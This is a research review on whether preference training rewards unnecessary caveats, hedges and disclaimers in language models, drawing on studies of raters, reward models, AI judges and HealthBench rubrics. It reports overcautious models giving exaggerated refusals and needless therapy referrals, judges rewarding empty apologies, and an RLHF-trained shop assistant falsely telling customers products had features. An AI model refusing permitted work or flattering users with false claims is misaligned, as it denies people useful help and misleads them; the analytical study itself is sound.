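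Raters' reactions to environmental advice may indicate how they treat superfluous warnings. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the advice was usually irrelevant. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged them to rent clothes or buy second-hand. If raters react the same way to an irrelevant warning, the penalty for a superfluous caveat is substantial. The comparison is imperfect, however, because environmental advice changes what the whole answer is about, while a single sentence of warning doesn't.

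Movva and colleagues point out that their features predict choices without necessarily causing them. Several feature descriptions also combine different behaviours, so a rater who chose against an answer that "expresses uncertainty/deflects" may have disliked only the deflection. In HH-RLHF, the features achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on LMArena.

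Most importantly for the hypothesis, each effect is an average over prompts. A 14-point loss for uncertainty could combine a large loss on easy questions with a gain on hard ones. Neither this study nor the word-count analysis separated prompts that warranted a caveat from those that didn't.

### Confident wording hides errors from raters

Raters can punish an answer for lacking a hedge only if they notice that the answer is doubtful. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording makes doubtful answers harder to notice. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some of the prompts included a hidden instruction to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and others an instruction to be authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality from 1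 to 5, and another marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

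Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the actual order. For every error that crowdworkers reported in the assertive answers, the researchers found about eleven, compared with fewer than two in the cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

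The researchers' sample of 300 answers covered five versions of the instructions, so each rate is based on roughly 50 to 60 answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%. Including them didn't change the overall conclusion.

Cautious answers also received the lowest quality scores, and perceived assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may also sound more assertive. In a separate experiment with ordinary answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less.

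This helps explain why raters might not punish missing hedges in practice, even if they would want to. Suppose a rater considers an unhedged error nine times as bad as a needless hedge but notices only one such error in eleven. The average penalty for an unhedged error is then 9/11, or about 0.8, compared with 1 for a needless hedge, so the imbalance reverses even though the rater's values haven't changed. Missing warnings should be easier to notice, because the question often makes the danger obvious. Most raters can see that a question about mixing cleaning products involves a hazard, but few can tell at a glance that a date in a history answer is wrong.

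A confidently worded answer can still contain superfluous warnings. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, how to make sloe gin. When instructed to be authoritative, it wrote that it would be delighted to help and that the user should consult a medical professional before drinking any alcohol, then began the recipe.

### Harmlessness labels

Comparing answers for harm is a different task from choosing the better answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful of two answers. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. The initial collection contained 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness.

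A rater looking for the more harmful answer has no reason to object to a needless warning. The penalty for an unnecessary caveat is therefore close to zero, so even a small penalty for a missing one favours adding caveats everywhere. This is the imbalance the hypothesis describes, but it comes from the question Anthropic asked, regardless of the raters' own tastes. The prompts also favoured caveats, because the crowdworkers were trying to elicit harm and a far larger share of their prompts called for caution than ordinary users' prompts would.

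Models trained on these data early in the project behaved much as the hypothesis predicts. Bai and colleagues report that many of them frequently gave "the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions". The models recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which greatly limited their usefulness.

Bai and colleagues thought they had over-optimised the models for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. The models' scores on harmful prompts had reached the upper end of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a harmful prompt, and it is easy to learn. The labels also taught the models only what to avoid. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer, so the data contained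 few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request beyond the first turn.

They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have raters choose the best response to harmful requests in future. The paper doesn't count the needless referrals or test the effect of changing the labels alone, so it is good evidence that the behaviour occurred but weaker evidence about the cause.

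Other work on these data mostly concerns evasion. *Constitutional AI* (2022) notes that models trained to be harmless tend to become more evasive and less helpful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, cites research suggesting that training on such preferences can make a model refuse harmless requests. Neither source reports how often answers contain needless warnings.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had more than 28 annotators, working with AI assistance, compare the same pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also made a version in which a single choice balanced the two. With separate labels, a needless warning could count against an answer's helpfulness without affecting its harmlessness.

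In Movva and colleagues' analysis of the single-choice version, the strongest effects concerned compliance. Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, the reverse of the preference on LMArena. None of the 16 features they describe measures warnings within an answer. Hedging and tentative language raised the win rate by 3 points, but giving a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing raised it by 9. The apparent preference for tentative language is probably noise, because only seven features had statistically significant effects and ten had effects larger than 3 points.

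Raters may have cared about warnings even though warnings aren't on that list. A dataset can show a preference for a feature only if the two answers in a pair differ in that feature. Ji and colleagues generated their answers with three fairly small models trained on general instructions. If those models rarely added warnings, or added them to both answers, the raters had little or no chance to choose between an answer with a warning and one without.

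### What the labelling instructions ask for

Anthropic asked raters to reward humility, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. In instructions that Bai and colleagues reproduce in part, Anthropic told raters that for important or sensitive questions the AI "should be even more humble, and encourage you to seek expert advice". This guidance was for the helpfulness task, so the harmlessness labels may not be the only source of the needless referrals to therapists.

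In one example from the guidance, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. The bad answer, described in the guidance as overconfident, invents a statistic and says that feeding the animals together always works. The good answer recommends introducing them slowly and seeing a vet, breeder or trainer if serious problems arise. In another example, a user asks the price of a flight. The preferred answer admits to having no current information and then gives a rough estimate, while the other only says it can't help.

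Anthropic also suggested to a selected group of raters that they could treat confident inaccuracy as harmful. A rater following this advice might mark an answer as harmful simply because it lacked a hedge. The guidance partly counters this by warning against filling time with "irrelevant chatter", but it doesn't specify when a referral to an expert becomes chatter.

Yet raters in HH-RLHF chose against uncertainty and deflection by 14 points. They may have ignored the instructions. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions, and the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers also often preferred answers with broken web links, despite instructions to reward only honest answers. But their choices may instead be compatible with the instructions. In both examples, the rewarded caveat accompanies useful advice,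 while the feature that lost 14 points describes uncertainty in place of a direct answer. The PRISM results allow for the same distinction.

Some developers have written a similar standard for AI judges. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a model whether an answer is harmful. One question in the prompt is whether the answer gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". An answer can fail that question by leaving out a caveat, but no question in the prompt penalises too many caveats.

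### The test that would settle the question

To test whether raters punish a missing caveat more than an unnecessary one, researchers must compare the same answer with and without the caveat, both on prompts that warrant it and on prompts that don't.

| | Prompt warrants the caveat | Prompt doesn't warrant it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the caveat | Useful caveat | Superfluous caveat |
| Answer without the caveat | Missing caveat | Plain answer |

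Raters would compare the two answers in each column. If the version with the caveat won 80% of comparisons on prompts that warranted it and 35% on prompts that didn't, the margins from an even split would be 30 and 15 points, a two-to-one imbalance in the direction the hypothesis predicts. With rates of 60% and 20%, the imbalance would be three to one in the other direction. Detecting a 5-point margin with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons per column.

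None of the studies above ran this test. Zhou et al. and Movva et al. analysed pairs of answers that differed in many ways at once. Hosking et al. deliberately changed the tone, but the models wrote new answers each time, so the content changed too. They also didn't sort the prompts by whether caution was appropriate.

The prompts would need to be as similar as possible, like the two questions about drug doses mentioned earlier. Experts who didn't take part in the rating would decide which prompts warranted a caveat. Adding a caveat also lengthens the answer, so some pairs should include a neutral sentence of the same length instead. Hedges, warnings and disclaimers would each need their own set of prompts because raters seem to treat them differently.

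Win rates alone can't measure how strongly raters feel, since a rater who always chose correctly would produce the same rates whatever the size of the two penalties. The researchers could ask raters how strong each preference is. Anthropic's interface already recorded this, but Bai and colleagues used it only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The researchers could also add a small flaw to the version with the caveat and increase it until raters switched to the other version.

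It would also help to ask some raters for the more helpful answer, some for the less harmful one, and some for the better one overall. If the imbalance appeared only among raters judging harm, developers could address it by changing the instructions. If it appeared in all three groups, it would more likely come from the raters than from the instructions.

The test would have to present some pairs twice, because raters often contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at cases in PRISM where the same person scored nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" once at 87 and once at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the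 time.

Removing inconsistent raters could bias the result. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If people who see more harm also want more warnings, which the study didn't test, the penalty for a missing warning would look larger in a panel of only consistent raters than it is among the people who produce preference data.

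## What reward models, AI judges and scoring rubrics reward and punish

Human ratings are only part of what shapes a model. During training, a reward model scores the answers. Many developers also leave some of the rating to an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Others grade answers against a rubric, a written list of points that a good answer should contain. Any of these can favour or penalise caveats in ways that the human raters did not.

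Reward models, AI judges and rubrics are also easier to test than people. A researcher can give a reward model thousands of pairs of answers that differ only in a caveat, which the studies of human raters did not do. The results for hedges go against the hypothesis, but rubrics and AI judges of safety give it more support.

### Hedged answers to factual questions

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in preference data, then tested a reward model trained on those data and released by the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses in 30 common phrasings, such as "I think it's". On average, plain responses scored 4.03, responses that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged responses scored −1.86.

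Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged responses corresponds to a 99.7% predicted probability that a rater would choose the plain one. In the training data, hedged texts had lost to plain ones only slightly more often than they won. The two results are not quite comparable, because a hedge makes up much of a one-line answer about a capital city and very little of a long summary. But if a reward model applied this penalty to every answer, a language model that hedged 20% of its answers before training would hedge fewer than one in a thousand afterward, even with training as gentle as β = 1.

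This test didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the reward model treats a warranted hedge differently from a superfluous one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, made that comparison. They took questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning, and wrote right and wrong answers in two forms: "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." They argue that a reward model capable of answering the question should rank the four versions in this order:

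1. the right answer, stated plainly
2. the right answer, hedged
3. a wrong answer, hedged
4. a wrong answer, stated plainly

Under this ranking, hedging is superfluous when the answer is right and warranted when it is wrong. Training a language model on such scores would encourage it to hedge only when it was likely to be wrong.

Fein and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used, along with four newer ones. One of the newer models led RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard for reward models.

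| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer outscored a plain wrong one (range over four benchmarks) | Fall in accuracy when the right answer was hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

All five models generally scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. Hedging the right answer made the models an average of 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. On the mathematics questions, all five scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not.

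The newer models lost 26 points of accuracy on average, while the older OpenAssistant model lost only 9. The older model had little accuracy to lose because it identified the right answer only about half the time to begin with, so its smaller drop doesn't mean it judges hedges better.

This experiment is close to the test proposed above, with reward models in place of human raters. Leaving out a warranted hedge usually raised an answer's score. If the reward models had learned the imbalance in the hypothesis, a wrong answer would have lost points for lacking a hedge, and more points than a right answer lost for having one.

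The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. When the Skywork Llama model ranked the right answer first, it scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged version 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When it ranked a wrong answer first, it still scored the plain version higher 87% to 100% of the time. The AllenAI model did much better on PlausibleQA, scoring the plain version higher on 85% of the questions it got right and 24% of those it got wrong. This shows that a reward model can treat the two cases differently, though the AllenAI model mostly didn't on the other three benchmarks.

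In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A good reward model would score "high" highest on questions it could answer and "low" highest on those it couldn't. The correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's success was 0.35 for the best of the five reward models and almost zero for the OpenAssistant model.

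The experiments used short answers to questions with one correct answer, and every hedge had the same wording. They did not test warnings, disclaimers, or hedges that explain the doubt. A hedge such as "this depends on whether you have liver disease" could help a reader even when the answer is right.

### Hedge words in longer advice

Reward models may treat hedges in longer answers quite differently. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied how reward models learn to favour harmful advice, and reported a result on hedging in an appendix. For comparison with their harmful training data, they made a harmless set of 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, in which the politer answer of each pair counted as better. The politer answers also contained more hedge words, with an average of 6.05 against 4.43 for the other answers.

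Puri and Prakash then took 799 new pairs of answers, in which one answer gave sound advice and the other gave harmful advice, and compared the difference in hedge words with the difference in score. The correlation rose from 0.07 before the extra training to 0.26 after it, so answers with more hedge words now tended to score higher.

The starting correlation of 0.07 means that hedge words made almost no difference to scores on advice. Yet one of the two reward models that gave those scores was the Skywork Llama model, which almost always marked down "I'm not entirely sure" in the tests by Fein and colleagues. A penalty for announcing doubt about a quiz answer may therefore not extend to the milder qualifications that people expect in advice about a headache or a pension.

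The increase suggests that a reward model can learn to favour hedges from little data. The original models had learned from 26 million pairs, and Puri and Prakash added only 1,000. But they had not set out to isolate hedging. The politer answers were also 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the other answers did. The reward model may have learned to favour length or warmth, which often accompany hedging.

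The correlation could also have risen without hedge words adding more to the score. The extra training narrowed the spread of scores, with the standard deviation falling from 13.3 to 2.3 in the Llama-based model. If both correlations are ordinary linear ones, the score difference associated with each additional hedge word fell by more than a third. Hedge words came to matter more in relative terms because the reward model distinguished less between answers in other ways. This could still affect a language model trained on the scores, since some training methods rescale them and respond only to relative differences.

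Favouring hedges could also make a reward model less safe, because it can lead the model to reward harmful advice that is cautiously worded. The harmful answers in the test contained more hedge words than the sound ones, 3.40 on average against 2.63. The original Llama-based model never scored a harmful answer above a sound one, but after the politeness training it did so in 9.5% of pairs. Puri and Prakash think the hedge words may account for this, though they note that the harmful answers were also more reassuring.

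### Vague answers

A model can also avoid being wrong by saying little that anyone could check. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the benefits of exercise. A specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague one says that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer expresses no doubt, but it commits to much less.

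To test vagueness separately from other qualities, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them vaguer, then rewrite those versions to remove the vagueness. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, reduces the risk that other effects of rewriting decide the result. They used 100 questions, mostly about language processing research, and took the majority choice of three people on each pair.

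On average, four reward models trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the vague answer much more often than people did. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers more often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less in the data used to train reward models, because such statements are harder to disprove. This would fit the earlier finding that raters missed most errors in confidently worded answers. A rater who does notice a specific error will prefer an answer too vague to be false.

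If both results hold more widely, preference training could discourage models from saying "I'm not sure whether it's A or B" and encourage a vague sentence that fits either. The reader would then get no definite answer and no sign that the answer is in doubt. This is conjecture, because neither study trained a language model against the reward models it tested.

The study also shows how much a reward model's preferences can differ from those of the people it learned from. Across the five features it covered (vagueness, length, lists, jargon and flattery), the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models amplified this slight preference so much that they disagreed with people on more than half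 of the jargon pairs. The OpenAssistant model's large penalty for hedges may be another example, since the raters it learned from only slightly disfavoured them.

### AI judges, refusals and apologies

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge receives instructions in ordinary language, and its choices may reflect its own safety training. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared the choices of two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with those of users on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

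Pasch used a trained classifier to sort the answers by whether they refused the request or answered it with a disclaimer, and by whether the reason was ethical or technical. A technical reason is a limit of the system, such as having no access to current news. Pasch counts any stated limitation or concern as a disclaimer if the answer still addresses the request, so ethical disclaimers include warnings.

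Users declared far more ties than the AI judges did, so the raw win rates are hard to compare. The table leaves out ties and gives the share of the remaining comparisons that each type of answer won, calculated from Pasch's figures.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer or refusal | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
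| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The AI judges and users differed most on ethical refusals, which won more than twice as often with the judges. Other evidence also suggests that users dislike refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated that, for about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers.

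The AI judges were more lenient than users towards refusals, but they also penalised disclaimers. For answers of equal length, an ethical disclaimer lowered the win rate by 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama 3. A technical disclaimer lowered it by 9, 6 and 12 points respectively. A developer who replaced users with these judges would therefore penalise refusals less, but would still penalise disclaimers.

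Like the studies of raters, this one averages over all prompts, so it doesn't separate useful disclaimers from superfluous ones. Ethical disclaimers appeared in only about 1% of the answers, and the classifier was right about 88% of the time, so some of those answers were probably mislabeled.

The results look very different when the judge has to decide which answer is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and made a copy of each that differed only in starting with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In one example, the apology came before a series of tweets asserting that chemtrails are real. The researchers asked 11 AI judges which version was safer, or whether the two were equally safe. The correct response was a tie, since the apology removed none of the harmful content.

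Nine of the 11 judges strongly favoured the version with the apology. Their net win rates for it (the share of wins minus the share of losses) ranged from 39 points to 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R Plus treated the two versions as almost equal, and Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a more realistic comparison, in which the judge saw answers from two different models and only one model's answers had the apology. The apology raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. The effect was smaller because the answers also differed in other ways, but it could still change which of two similar models appeared safer.

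GPT-4o, a judge in both studies, penalised disclaimers when Pasch asked it for the better answer, but favoured an empty apology by 83 points when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked it for the safer one. Disclaimers and apologies are different kinds of wording, but the contrast suggests, as Anthropic's harmlessness labels did, that the question a judge is asked can matter more than the choice of judge.

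This is the best evidence from AI judges for the hypothesis. A language model trained on such judgments could score higher by opening every answer with the same apology, which would then give readers no information. But the apology is a false refusal, and the test doesn't show how the judges would score an accurate warning. All the prompts concerned safety, so it also doesn't show whether the judges would reward an apology before an answer on another subject, such as a recipe. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by the apology.

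### Length as a rival cause

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers partly on a preference for longer answers, and even a small reward for length could have this effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score for every 20 extra words, and a stock disclaimer is 20 words long. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by about 7.4, so a model that included disclaimers in 20% of its answers before training would include them in 65% afterward. Disclaimers are also an easy way to add length, because the same sentence fits almost any answer.

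Pasch's data show how length can hide a penalty for caveats. When users judged, answers with an ethical disclaimer won 38% of their comparisons, counting ties, and ordinary answers won 36%. Once Pasch controlled for length and some other differences, the disclaimers lowered the win rate by 6 points. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate by 11 points when users judged, 6 when GPT-4o judged and 14 when Llama 3 judged. If length accounts for the whole change from a 2-point lead to a 6-point deficit among users, answers with ethical disclaimers were about three quarters of a standard deviation longer than ordinary ones. One extra sentence would rarely add that much length, so these answers were probably longer in other ways too.

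A reward model trained on such choices could learn that length is good and disclaimers are bad, or that disclaimers make no difference. Both would fit the raw win rates, but the first would reward a language model most for long answers without disclaimers, while the second would not reward it for removing them.

Reward models also differ in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues had a model expand right answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with the same wrong answers. The OpenAssistant model scored the short right answer above the wrong one 49.5% of the time and the expanded one 83.7% of the time. In the four newer models, expanding the right answer lowered the rate by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. The developers of these newer models had selected their training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude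 that this can overcorrect.

Longer answers can still score higher with the newer models. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the Skywork Llama model's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length. A longer answer to an open question often contains more information, while padding a finished mathematics solution adds nothing useful. A warning at the end of an advice answer could raise its score even if the same number of extra words would lower the score of a mathematics solution.

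The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is also mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the models they tested chose padded answers in about 60% of pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that, in safety comparisons, rewording one model's answers at greater length changed its win rate by less than 2.5 points. When judges compared an answer with a longer version of itself, several favoured the shorter one. These longer versions kept the same meaning, while longer answers in earlier studies may have won because they contained more content.

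A preference for longer answers explains some caveats better than others. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the OpenAssistant model rewarded padding most clearly, yet it scored answers with "I think it's" far below plain answers, even though the hedge made them longer. In short answers, its penalty for hedging must have been larger than any reward for the extra words. A preference for length is a more plausible cause of disclaimers and warnings attached to long answers, where a reward model may not strongly penalize the wording.

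The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If models add caveats because training rewards length, preference training should also increase other filler, such as closing summaries and restatements of the question, and caveats should become rarer when developers remove the reward for length. If judges penalise missing caveats, models should add them even without a reward for length.

### What a rubric leaves free

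Rubrics can produce the hypothesized imbalance even if no one prefers caveats. HealthBench, which tests how well models handle conversations about health, is a prominent example of rubric grading. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the grading criteria.

Each criterion is worth a number of points, and criteria for things that an answer shouldn't contain have negative points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the grader adds up the points for the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the maximum possible, so an answer that earns 5 points out of 10 scores 0.5. An answer always loses points for omitting a caveat that the rubric requires, but it loses none for adding a superfluous caveat that no negative criterion covers.

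Suppose a developer trains a model on scores like these, and the model doesn't see the rubric when it writes an answer. It could add ten caveats, each with a 10% chance of being on the rubric and earning 5 points. The table shows the average effect of adding all ten under different rules for the unnecessary ones.

| Deduction for superfluous caveats | Average points gained from required caveats | Average points deducted | Net effect |
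|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 points once, however many there are | 5 | about 3 | about +2 |
| 1 point for each | 5 | 9 | −4 |

With no deduction for superfluous caveats, S in the earlier threshold formula is zero, so adding any caveat that might be on the rubric raises the expected score. A single deduction for clutter doesn't solve the problem, because once the answer has incurred it, further caveats lose no more points. Deducting 1 point for each superfluous caveat raises the threshold to 1 / (5 + 1), or about 17%, and the model's expected score is then higher if it leaves all ten out.

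The third rule is hard to put into a rubric. A physician can list the two or three warnings that an answer about chest pain needs, but not every warning it doesn't need. A general criterion such as "contains unnecessary caveats" avoids the list, but it leaves the grader to decide which caveats are unnecessary and to scale the deduction to their number. The prompt for AI judges described earlier has the same problem.

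In an example from HealthBench's hedging theme, a user asks for the final cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. *HealthBench in Action* reports the reply of DR. INFO, a medical assistant built on a language model. DR. INFO said it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little information, listed possible causes ranging from dehydration to infections, and recommended seeing a healthcare professional.

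Hedging was warranted in the headache conversation, so conversations like it measure the hit rate. To measure the false-alarm rate, a rubric also needs questions with clear answers, such as whether paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, and criteria that subtract points for hedging on them. Without such questions, a model that hedged on everything would get full marks.

Another option is to penalize length. The *HealthBench* page on LLMReference, a site that compiles model scores, includes length-adjusted scores where available, to reduce the advantage of wordy answers. One entry, which the site attributes to OpenAI's system card for a preview of GPT-5.6, lists the adjusted score alongside a raw score of 55.6 and an average answer length of 1,764 characters.

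A length penalty lowers the score for every superfluous caveat without anyone having to list them. But it penalizes a stock phrase as much as an equally long warning that could save someone's life. If the penalty is too small, the stock phrase stays, and if it is too large, the model may drop warnings that the physicians gave only a few points.

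## How often models add caveats after preference training

If raters and reward models penalize hedges, preference training should make hedges rarer, and if they reward warnings, it should make warnings more common. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some compared the same model before and after preference training, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. Others counted caveats in successive commercial models, which shows how the responses users receive have changed but seldom shows why.

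### The same model before and after training

Zhou and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare three versions of GPT-3: a base model that had only learned to predict text, a version that OpenAI had trained on example answers, and a version that it had trained with RLHF. The first two versions used more hedges than confident wording, and the RLHF version did the opposite. Training on example answers alone therefore hadn't produced the reversal. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same change between their base and chat versions, but Meta had used both kinds of training on the chat models, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

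The direction fits the raters' slight dislike of hedges. But 40 of the 49 prompt templates asked the model to express its certainty, so the comparison mostly shows which wording a model chose when asked for one, and doesn't establish that hedges became rarer in ordinary use. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers from nine deployed models contained any hedge or confident marker. Two of the smaller deployed models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, were exceptions to the pattern and still hedged more often than they expressed confidence. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

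Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. In a simulated shop, customers asked the models for a feature, such as 5G support. The assistant's product information showed that the cheapest item had the feature, showed that the item lacked it, or left this unknown. A second model judged whether the assistant had claimed the feature was present, claimed it was absent, or expressed uncertainty. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B expressed uncertainty.

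| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The item has the feature | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| The item lacks the feature | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Only the first row describes warranted hedges, and training reduced those most. It cut the odds of an uncertain reply about fifteenfold when the assistant didn't know the answer, and between five- and tenfold when it did. Instead of hedging, the model usually told customers what they hoped to hear. In 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%, it claimed that the item had the unknown feature. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts but not more confused about them.

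Vague wording became more common at the same time. Liang and colleagues counted what they call weasel words, which are qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "may help improve results in some cases" said of a product. These rose by 26.8% in the shop and by just under 10% in two other sets of prompts, one covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and the other political topics. The increase gives some support to an idea that the tests of reward models could only suggest, that training can replace "I'm not sure" with a sentence too vague to be wrong. A researcher could therefore find more hedging after RLHF by counting words such as "may", but much less by counting admissions of ignorance.

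The figures for weasel words are the weaker part of the study. An AI judge counted them, and it matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but those raters barely agreed on what counted as a weasel word. The shop setting is also unusual because customers rated the assistant before they could discover that a claim was false, which rewarded optimism. People asking about a rash may respond differently to reassurance.

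Newer open models allow finer comparisons, because some developers release a copy of the model after each stage of training. *Not X, but When* (2026) used twelve such copies, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, to study a Mandarin phrase that chat models overuse. Some of the copies had been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses raters' choices without a separate reward model. The twelve used the phrase between 0 and 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models. So a verbal habit can be common in commercial models but rare in open ones that have had preference training. Counting caveats in Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 could show how each stage changed those models, but might not explain the habits of ChatGPT or Claude.

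Preference training also doesn't always push models in the same direction. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied DPO to several models that had already learned from example answers, and measured how often they refused harmless and harmful requests. DPO moved different models in opposite directions. Refusals are a separate behaviour from caveats, but caveats could easily vary in the same way, since the effect of training depends on the pairs in the data and on how the model behaved beforehand.

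### The decline of the medical disclaimer

The best-known count of caveats across commercial models covers only medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They collected the questions from common web searches and health sites, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

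Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The table gives the rates that Sharma and colleagues report for individual models, by year of release.

| Developer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 26.3% | GPT-4: 16.5%; GPT-4 Turbo: 14.7% | | GPT-4.5: 0% |
| Google | | | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |
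| Anthropic | | | Claude 3 Opus: 7.3%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |
| xAI | | Grok Beta: 6% | | Grok 3: 0% |
| Average of all models tested | 26.3% | 12.4% | 7.5% | 0.97% |

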